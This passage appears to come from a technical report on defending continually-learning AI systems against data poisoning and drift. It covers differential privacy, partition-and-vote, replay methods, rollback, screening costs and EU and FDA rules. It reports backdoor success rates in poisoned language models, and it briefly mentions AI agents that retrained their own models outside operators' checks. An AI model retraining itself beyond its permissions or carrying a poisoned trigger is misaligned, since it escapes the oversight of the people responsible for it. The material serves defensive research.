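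Local rules do not have to pass the threshold, although the guardrail receives counts of the reports that support and contradict them. A single false report could be enough to create a local rule if it closely resembles a genuine report with the opposite label. An operator could reduce this risk by testing the guardrail with and without each new rule, on past requests with known correct answers, before using the rule.

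## Limiting the effect of data that is admitted

All the screening methods described so far estimate what data will do, and they can miss a behavior that nobody thought to measure. An operator can instead train in a way that limits how much any example can change the system, whatever the example contains, and the strictest of these limits are mathematically guaranteed.

### Differential privacy

Researchers developed differential privacy to protect personal data, by making a trained model depend very little on any one record. This also makes it hard for one record to corrupt the model. A training procedure A is ε-differentially private if

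P(A(D′) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D) ∈ O)

for all data sets D and D′ that differ by one example, and for every set of possible outcomes O. P is the probability over the random elements of training, and a smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. Practical versions add a tiny allowance, δ, to the right-hand side, which the calculations here leave out.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, extended the bound to an attacker who changes k examples. If the attacker changes them one at a time, the data go from D₀ to D₁ and so on to D_k. Each change multiplies the probability by at most e^ε, so

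P(A(D_k) ∈ O) ≤ e^(kε) · P(A(D₀) ∈ O)

Suppose ε is 0.5, and training on clean data has a 0.1% chance of producing an assistant with some dangerous habit. One poisoned example can raise that chance to at most 0.165%, and ten can raise it to at most 14.8%. For fourteen, the formula gives a limit of 110%, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 100%.

The bound covers every outcome, including behaviors that nobody has named, and it also applies to the average of a behavior measure B. However, it weakens quickly as the group of examples grows. In the coding assistant example, 50 conversations raised harmful compliance from 5% to 7%. To guarantee in advance that no 50 conversations could have a larger effect, the operator would need e^(50ε) ≤ 1.4, or an ε of at most 0.0067. Experiments with language models typically use values of ε between 1 and 16.

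The usual training method clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and then adds random noise. The operator must also decide what counts as one example. For Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model with 1 billion weights, an example is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and each repeat of a sequence counts as a separate example. Under a rule like this, a user who contributes 100 long conversations counts as many examples, so the guarantee against that user is much weaker.

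### Protection in practice, and its price

*Amulet* (2025) tested private training against a backdoor in a version of Llama-3.2-3B adapted to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The training set had 67,349 records. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer.

| Poisoned records | Ordinary training | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
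| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

At 67 records the formula gives no guarantee for either value of ε, yet the defense worked almost perfectly. Ma and colleagues had also found that private training resisted their attacks better than the theory predicted. But an operator can't count on this extra protection. *Amulet* cites work on simpler models in which private training made poisoning more effective.

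Accuracy on the film reviews fell by at most 2.0 points at ε = 8 and 7.6 points at ε = 1. It fell much more on other tasks. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), private fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-1B at ε = 8 lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 77.1% on AG, which tests sorting news by topic. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 48.3%. Guessing among the three options would give about 33%.

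Private training from scratch also reduces a model's performance. *VaultGemma*, trained with ε ≤ 2, answered 11.2% of questions correctly on the trivia test TriviaQA, compared with 39.8% for Google's similarly sized Gemma 3. Its developers say it is about as useful overall as non-private models from about five years earlier.

For a system that learns from use, the most serious drawback may be the loss of rare but correct information. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned the model GPT-J 6B on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products released after its original training. They then had it write articles on those products and checked each claim. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. With differentially private fine-tuning, the share was 33.8% at ε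 = 16 and 31.6% at the stricter ε = 8, which showed no gain. A fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it. A cap strict enough to suppress a poisoned example from one user would also suppress a valuable correction.

### Partition and vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtained a guarantee without adding noise. Their method has three steps:

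1. Assign each training example to one of k shares, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example's content.
2. Train a separate model on each share, with all randomness fixed.
3. Give each new input to all k models and return the answer with the most votes.

An added example enters only one share, so it can change only one model's vote. At worst, it moves a vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 20, with 10 votes for other answers. After 24 such changes, the leading answer still wins 46 to 44, so up to 24 poisoned examples cannot change the result, however cleverly the attacker writes them. A 25th could produce a tie, which the tie-breaking rule might settle either way. Editing an existing example counts as two changes, because it can remove the example from one share and add it to another.

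The calculation compares the current vote with the vote after further changes to the training data. It therefore doesn't require clean data, but it cannot detect poison that is already there.

Levine and Feizi could guarantee the classification of at least half of the test images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against more than 500 added examples. The same guarantee held against only nine on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are harder to classify. Each model learns from a small part of the data, so on harder tasks the models are weaker and their votes are closer. Even a unanimous vote of 100 models cannot guarantee an answer against more than 50 added examples. A guarantee against 250, the number that created backdoors in the pretraining experiments, would take at least 500 models.

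### Why text is harder than classification

A classifier picks one answer from a short list, while a language model chooses thousands of tokens in sequence, each depending on the earlier ones. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, explain that a vote among the models on the tenth token is informative only if the first nine stay the same. If an attacker changes the second token, all the models must continue a different text, and the guarantees for later tokens no longer apply.

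The original guarantee also fails when poisoning only rewords an answer harmlessly, such as by changing its opening from "You should" to "To clean". Ghitu and Wicker therefore also calculate how many poisoned examples it would take to produce a particular harmful token or phrase. If a harmful answer has 5 votes in the vote of 70 to 20, the attacker would have to move 33 votes to it from the leader, giving 38 to 37. Forcing this answer is therefore harder than just changing which answer wins.

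Splitting the training data among several models and having them vote can guarantee an agent's tool calls against attackers who modify up to 0.5% of the data. In tests with actual backdoor attacks, this method also cut the attacks' success rate from between 40% and 48% to below 6%. Training takes little extra computation, since each model sees only its own share of the data, but every model must run for every token. With 100 full models, each answer takes roughly 100 times the computation. Sharing most of the weights between the models reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee.

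### Attackers who adapt between rounds

The guarantees above apply to a fixed data set, not to an attacker who adapts to each update of a live system. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, derived a bound for this case. In each round the system moves from weights θ to new weights θ′ after seeing one example. With a fixed probability q, the example comes from an attacker who knows the current weights and the whole history. If ℓ(θ) is the harm the system does with weights θ, then for any function λ

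long-run average harm ≤ max over θ and z of {ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)}

where z is the attacker's example. The proof uses a general result about optimization, but the idea is fairly simple. Each round's final value of λ is the next round's starting value, so over many rounds the changes in λ cancel out and only the average harm remains. That average can't exceed the worst value possible in a single round. Bose and colleagues search for the λ that gives the lowest bound.

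A system that estimates an average shows why the effect of attackers' data can be bounded. Suppose the system updates its estimate θ with each new example z by θ′ = (1 − η)θ + ηz, where η is the step size. If attackers supply 1% of the examples, and each of theirs must lie within 10 of the true average, then in the long run they can shift the expected estimate by at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, whatever their strategy, because each update reduces the weight of earlier examples.

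The method requires a limit on what an attacker's example can contain. It also assumes that ordinary data always come from the same distribution, which is not true of a chatbot whose answers influence what users write next. Because the bound is on a long-run average, it allows short periods of much greater harm.

So far, Bose and colleagues can compute the bound only for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. Their experiment closest to a deployed chatbot used HelpSteer, a public set of answers rated for qualities such as helpfulness. They used BERT, an older language model, to convert each prompt and answer into features, reduced these to the 30 most informative directions, and trained a linear reward model to predict the ratings. Poorly chosen training settings left the reward model vulnerable, according to both the bound and simulated attacks, while settings with a lower bound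 made it more robust. An operator could use the bound to choose settings for a small reward model of this kind, but it provides no guarantee for a language model trained on those rewards.

### Replaying old data and staying close to the old model

Methods from continual learning set softer limits, which make unwanted change less likely without ruling it out. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared several of them. They gave LLaMA2-7B safety training, then fine-tuned it on mathematics, film reviews or code, sometimes with harmful examples mixed in. The main methods were:

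- **Dark experience replay (DER):** store some safety prompts x with the safe model's output scores z, and add the penalty λ‖f_θ(x) − z‖² for departing from them.
- **A-GEM:** store safety examples, and if a training step would increase the loss on them, remove the part of the step that does so.
- **Learning without Forgetting:** keep the model's internal state on the new data close to that of the safe model.
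- **Elastic weight consolidation:** add the penalty Σ_i (λ/2)F_i(θ_i − θ_i^safe)², where F_i estimates how much weight i matters for safe behavior.
- **MagMax:** merge the models afterward, keeping for each weight whichever stage's change was largest.

The table shows how often the model fulfilled harmful requests after training on mathematics. The last column gives its score on mathematics problems after training on clean data.

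| Method | Clean data | 10% harmful | 30% harmful | Math score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 84.8% | 24.8% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.8% | 22.0% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 16.6% | not tested | 22.6% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 2.7% | 59.9% | 20.4% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | not tested | not tested | 23.8% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | not tested | not tested | 22.8% |

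DER was the most reliable method, and it needed few stored examples. Reducing these from 250 to 50 raised harmful compliance after training on the 10% mixture only from 2.3% to 3.5%. But DER made the model refuse 14.4% of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. With Learning without Forgetting, which stores no safety data, the model refused only 3.0% of these requests, but the method's protection failed when harmful examples reached 20% of the data.

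A deployed system receives many updates in sequence. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two models on three harmless tasks in turn and compared two forms of replay. One trained the model on 500 stored prompts with good answers, 350 of them refusals of harmful requests. The other used the same prompts but only trained the model to match the original model's output scores, as DER does. The table shows results averaged over three task orders.

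| Training | Mistral-7B: harmful requests fulfilled | Mistral-7B: harmless requests refused | Llama-3-8B: harmful requests fulfilled | Llama-3-8B: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| New tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Replay of good answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matching of old outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
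| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Matching old outputs preserves the original model's faults along with its strengths. Mistral fulfilled about half of the harmful requests at the start and continued to do so. Alssum and colleagues got much better results from the same technique because their starting model had just been through safety training. Scores on the new tasks were similar with and without replay, so an operator who measured only those scores would miss both the loss of safety and the excessive refusals.

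An operator can also add alignment training to every update. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a small amount of character training, which reinforces the model's general values and manner, before each daily release. This proposal is untested, and the results for Mistral suggest that the mixture of examples matters. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado raised the share of harmless prompts in the stored set from 30% to 50%, Mistral's refusal rate for harmless requests fell by 11 to 15 points, but the rate at which it fulfilled harmful ones rose by 1 to 6 points.

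### Keeping a trait out while training on it

Sometimes an operator wants the useful content of a data set but not a trait that comes with it, such as overconfidence. In inoculation prompting, the operator adds an instruction to show the trait, such as "Answer with complete confidence", to the training prompts. The operator leaves the answers unchanged and removes the instruction after training. Because the instruction already makes overconfident answers more likely, training does less to make the model overconfident in general.

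Bhalla and colleagues describe the effect as explaining the trait away. The instruction accounts for the trait to the extent that it makes the answer more probable, and the log-linear score measures this same increase in probability. An operator could therefore use a prompt to search for a suspected trait and, if the scores are high, reuse the prompt to keep the model from learning it.

Steering during training instead changes the model's activations. While the model trains, the operator adds a direction for the unwanted trait, such as a persona vector, then removes it before release. The added vector already produces the trait, so the weights need to change less to produce it. Subtracting the direction for a wanted trait during training strengthens that trait. In reinforcement learning, the operator can also subtract a score for the unwanted trait from the reward, giving r′ = r − λs, where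 s measures how strongly the answer shows the trait.

Bhalla and colleagues tested these methods on Llama-3.1-8B by adding one of five traits to 5% of the training data. The traits included overconfidence, formality and a habit they called Goblin Weave. Without protection, the model learned every trait. Inoculation prompting, steering and the reward correction all reduced the traits substantially, though by different amounts. Removing tokens that expressed a trait was less reliable for broad traits, which show in the whole answer rather than particular words.

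The operator must know which trait to suppress, so these methods do not help with a side effect that nobody suspects. Because the model was trained on the trait alongside an instruction, it might show the trait again when a user's prompt resembles that instruction. The operator should test for this before release.

### Rolling back and unlearning

If harmful data get through, the operator can return to a checkpoint saved before the update, much as OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o. Storage is not a serious obstacle. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 GB, so saving a copy every five hours for a year would take about 28 TB. Saving only adapters would take far less.

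Rollback becomes harder the later the operator discovers the problem. If the system updates every five hours and the operator discovers the problem after ten days, they must discard 48 updates or repeat them without the harmful examples. Repeating them requires the old data and a record of which examples went into each update.

Unlearning methods are meant to remove an example's effect from the current model without repeating the training. The two-step example from the discussion of metagradients shows why this is hard. A weight starts at 0, moves to 2 after example 1, and moves to 4 after example 2. Going back to 0 and repeating only the second step gives exactly 3, so removing example 1 should change the weight by −1. Subtracting the original update from example 1 gives 2, which is too low because the second step had already undone half of that update. Another common approach is to train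 in reverse to increase the loss on example 1, but this does nothing at first because the slope of that loss is zero at 4.

Tests of unlearning can also be misleading. O'Neill and colleagues found that a model that fails every question about a fact may still retain much of what it learned. A stricter test compares the model with one retrained without the example, but an operator that already has the retrained model can release that one instead.

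Some of the methods described earlier make removal easier. With partition and vote, removing one example completely requires retraining only the model that used its share of the data, which is about 1% of the work if there are 100 models. With differential privacy and a small ε, one example has so little effect that removing it hardly matters, although this is not true of a large group of examples.

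Restoring earlier weights does not remove what the affected version has already produced. Its answers may be among the conversations collected for the next update, and an agent may have copied a bad note into new notes. The operator has to trace and screen those records too, or the next update may bring the behavior back.

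## Combining the checks: cost, errors and legal duties

Because a bad update is difficult to undo, operators have good reason to catch harmful data first, but they cannot afford to run the most accurate checks on every example. They have to decide which checks to run on which examples, and what to do with the many harmless examples that the checks flag. In some industries, the law also affects these decisions.

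### One day's data in operations and dollars

Suppose a model with 70 billion weights receives a million examples a day, each 2,000 tokens long, for a total of 2 billion tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. One forward pass over the day's data therefore takes

2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10⁹) = 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations

Gradients also require a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Computing gradients for every example brings the total to 8.4 × 10²⁰ operations, the same as training on the data once.

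Testing a separate copy of the model for each example takes far more compute. With 2,000 test prompts per copy and 500 tokens per prompt, including the answer, a million copies would process 10¹² tokens. That takes 1.4 × 10²³ operations, 500 times as many as the forward pass, not counting any training. Measuring each example's counterfactual effect Δ_B directly would also require repeating the day's training a million times, leaving out a different example each time.

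We can convert these figures into money by assuming that a GPU such as Nvidia's H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of its peak, and rents for $3 an hour. Rental prices vary, and the costs below change in proportion.

| Check on one day's data | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass over every example | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 194 | $580 |
| Gradient of every example | 8.4 × 10²⁰ | 583 | $1,750 |
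| Testing one copy per example | 1.4 × 10²³ | 97,200 | $292,000 |
| Retraining without each example in turn | 8.4 × 10²⁶ | 583 million | $1.75 billion |

The tests alone would need about 4,000 GPUs running continuously. The real number would probably be higher, because GPUs work less efficiently when a model writes answers than when it reads text. Even with that much computation, 2,000 prompts per copy would be far too few to detect the effect of a typical single conversation.

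Checks that read the text vary just as widely in cost. A classifier with 1 billion weights could process the day's data for about $8, while having Claude Opus 4.8 read every example would cost about $12,500 at the prices given earlier.

### Which checks to run first

The usual order is to run inexpensive checks on everything, compute gradients for part of the data and run trial updates on groups of examples. If the three checks cost c₁, c₂ and c₃ per example, and the first two pass on fractions p₁ and p₂ of what they receive, the average cost per example is

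c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃

In this case, the operator could start by running one forward pass over all the data and projecting the activations onto directions for unwanted traits, which would cost $580. Computing gradients for the most suspicious 10% of the data would add $175. The operator could then use the gradients to choose ten groups of 1,000 examples for trial updates.

For each group, the operator trains six copies on the group plus 10,000 trusted examples and compares them with six copies trained on the trusted examples alone. The operator can reuse the second set for every group. These 66 runs, including 2,000 test prompts for each copy, would cost about $1,280. The whole sequence would cost about $2,040, slightly more than training on the day's data.

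An operator could instead divide all the data into 100 batches of 10,000 examples and train one copy of the model on each. This would cost about $1,780, only slightly more than computing the gradients. But single runs are noisy, and six runs per batch would raise the cost to $10,700. If a batch failed the test, the operator would also still have to search its 10,000 examples.

The cheapest check can depend on the number of behaviors. For 20 behaviors, the log-linear score would cost about $12,200, while gradients would cost $1,750 plus the cost of preparing one vector per behavior. Those vectors would need 2.8 terabytes uncompressed, so memory may be a bigger obstacle than computing time.

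OpenAI already uses signals that take little compute to choose data for closer study. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes LASER, which combines simple logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find the data most worth evaluating. In other work, OpenAI had AI judges review conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's published rules for its models. Neither method decides which data may shape a model's future behavior.

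When each check passes only the examples it flags to the next, harmful examples can be lost at every stage. If three checks each flag 90% of the harmful examples they receive, only 73% of the original harmful examples are flagged by all three. The first check matters most, because later checks never receive the harmful examples it misses.

### Ten harmful examples in a million

Suppose 10 of the million examples are harmful, and a check catches 90% of harmful examples and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It finds 9 harmful examples and flags 9,999.9 harmless ones on average, or about 10,000. In general, if h is the share of harmful examples that the check catches, f is the false-alarm rate and π is the share of all examples that are harmful, the share of flagged examples that are actually harmful is

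hπ / [hπ + f(1 − π)]

Here, only 0.09% of flagged examples are harmful, or about one in 1,100. At two minutes per flagged example, reviewers need 334 hours, or an eight-hour day for 42 people. For half of the flagged examples to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.0009%.

The check still makes the search much easier, because harmful examples are about 90 times as common in the flagged data as in the whole set. If a signal only doubled their frequency, like the worsening mood in OpenAI's conversations, 20 in a million flagged examples would be harmful.

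A second check with the same accuracy would reduce the flagged examples from about 10,000 to 108, of which 8 would be harmful. Reviewers could read these in under four hours. These figures hold only if the two checks make independent errors, which is unlikely if both judge the text. A content filter and an LLM reader may both flag a harmless conversation about medicines for the same reason. Two checks that use different information, such as text and gradients, may be better, but the operator still has to measure how often they make the same mistake.

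Rejecting an example if any check flags it has the opposite effect. Three independent checks with the accuracy above would catch 99.9% of harmful examples but flag about 29,700 harmless ones.

Harmful examples are so rare that it is hard to measure how many a check misses. A random sample of 1,000 accepted examples would probably contain none. The operator can instead add 200 known harmful examples to the data before screening and remove them before training. If the check catches 180, its estimated catch rate is 90%, with a standard error of about two percentage points. The estimate applies only to the kinds of harm the operator thought to include.

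### Who loses their examples

Rejecting 10,000 examples removes only 1% of the data, but the loss may fall mainly on a few users. Suppose 2,000 of the day's examples come from speakers of a dialect, and the check wrongly flags 30% of them because they look unusual. The operator loses 600 of these examples, but the overall false-alarm rate rises only from 1% to about 1.06%, an increase the operator could easily miss.

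The loss can grow over time. A model that learns less from these users may serve them worse, so some may stop using it and send even fewer examples for the next update. The same can happen to users with rare diseases or unusual jobs, and to anyone who corrects a mistake that most users never notice, even though the system has the most to learn from their examples.

An operator can look for the problem by measuring false alarms separately for each group. It can also hold flagged examples for review instead of deleting them immediately. Reading the 600 dialect examples would take about 20 hours at two minutes each. If that is too long, the operator could admit a limited number from many accounts and test their joint effect with a trial update. This keeps some of the information while limiting what one attacker can contribute.

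### Small effects that add up

A limit on each example's effect does not limit their combined effect. Suppose an operator rejects any example predicted to raise harmful compliance by more than 0.01 percentage points. A thousand examples that each raise it by 0.005 points would all pass, and if their effects add up, they would raise it by 5 points.

No practical limit on each example's effect solves this. If the effects add up, the operator would have to limit each example to 0.000001 points to guarantee that a million of them add no more than one point in total, and that is far below what any test can measure.

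The operator can instead set a budget for each behavior measure B and add up the predicted effects of everything in the update:

Σ_i Δ_B(z_i) ≤ budget

If the total is too high, the operator holds back the highest-scoring examples until it is low enough. However, errors in the scores also affect the total. If each score has an independent random error of 0.001 points, the error in the sum of a million scores is about one point. A consistent error of only 0.00001 points per score would shift the sum by 10 points. The operator therefore needs to compare the predicted total with the result of a trial update.

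Small changes also add up across updates, so the budget has to cover both each day's change and the total change since a fixed reference version.

### Updates that bypass the checks

None of these checks help with an update that never reaches them. A supplier may replace the underlying model, an employee may load an untested adapter, or an agent may write instructions to a file that nobody treats as memory. In September 2026 the security company Irregular reported on AI agents that retrained their own models, which an operator's normal checks may not cover either.

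Operators can reduce this risk by restricting which people and programs can change the weights or the memory store. They can also set the server to load only weights whose digital fingerprint matches an approved version. These controls make sure that updates go through the checks for harm, but they don't detect harmful updates themselves.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets special requirements for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or in certain medical devices. An ordinary coding assistant does not become high-risk just because it learns from its users.

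The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that "possibly biased outputs" influence later inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops with appropriate measures. Where appropriate, their security measures must prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

Article 15 does not limit how far a system's behavior may drift, require a particular screening method, or explain which outputs count as biased. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes feedback loops more broadly, as one reason the data a model receives in use can diverge from its training data. ChatGPT's growing habit of mentioning goblins was a feedback loop under that description, but it is unclear whether a similar habit in a high-risk system would count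 as biased output.

A high-risk system must also go through a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. But for a system that keeps learning, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

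The European Union's *Annex IV* (2024) lists what this documentation must contain. The provider must describe the planned changes in detail and explain the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. It must also provide its testing procedures and signed, dated test reports, including reports on the planned changes.

The provider therefore presents most of its evidence before the first update, and Article 43 does not require separate approval for each planned update. For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Some biometric systems need an assessment by an independent organization.

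It is difficult to say how precisely a provider can determine a change in advance. The provider can specify the source of the data, the training procedure and a maximum error rate, but it cannot list every possible side effect. Because the exception covers changes to "performance", describing the training procedure alone is probably not enough. Article 43 does not settle what happens when an update follows the documented procedure but produces unexpected behavior.

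The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements in Article 15. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The postponement does not mention the part of the Act that contains Article 43, so Article 43 appears to keep the general date of August 2, 2026. However, the requirements that an Article 43 assessment checks take effect only on the later dates.

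Systems put on the market before the rules apply must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The regulation does not specify whether learning from use can count as a change in design. A system released in 2027 could have very different weights two years later, even if its developers had not changed its structure or training procedure.

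The regulation also makes it easier to check whose examples the screening removes. Under strict conditions, providers and deployers may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct harmful bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. An operator could then compare false-alarm rates between ethnic groups if other data, including synthetic data, were not enough. The new provision allows but does not require such checks for systems that are not high-risk.

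The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor their systems' performance after release. According to the Act's introduction, as reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, this monitoring is key to addressing risks from systems that keep learning. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

### Change control plans for medical devices

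In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. Manufacturers generally need a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets them avoid repeated reviews if the FDA authorizes a predetermined change control plan along with the device.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts of a plan for devices with AI:

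- a description of each planned modification, including how often updates will happen and whether software will make them automatically
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing updates
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, with steps to reduce the risks

The FDA's August 2025 version of the guidance keeps these parts. The recommendations are not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorized plan will probably need a new review before making the change.

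The FDA asks for more specific evidence before each update than Article 43 requires. The manufacturer should test the modified device against criteria it set in advance, using data kept separate from the training data. If the device fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it should record the result and not implement the modification. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

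The tests should compare the new version with both the previous version and the original device. The comparison with the original can reveal a decline too gradual to show between consecutive versions.

The manufacturer should also check specifications that the update was not meant to change but might affect. This tests for side effects, but only those that the device's specifications cover.

The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how their training and test data will represent the intended patients, including by age, sex, ethnicity and severity of disease. A screening rule that removed most examples from one group would make this harder to show. The guidance does not require manufacturers to estimate the effect of each example, and it sets no general limit on how much a device may change.

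Plans work best for narrow changes. The FDA recommends limiting a plan to a small number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining a program to accept images from a new scanner. The device must also keep its intended use. In a presentation, the FDA described the first part of a plan as what the manufacturer "intends the algorithm to become as it learns". That is much easier to specify for a program that measures tumors than for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

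The guidance also covers automatic updates and devices that learn differently at different hospitals. For automatic updates, the FDA suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on what can change and encourages them to discuss their plans with the agency early. When devices learn locally, each hospital's version may need its own tests. Reliably detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7% takes about 2,200 independent cases for each version, and a small hospital may not see that many relevant patients in several years.
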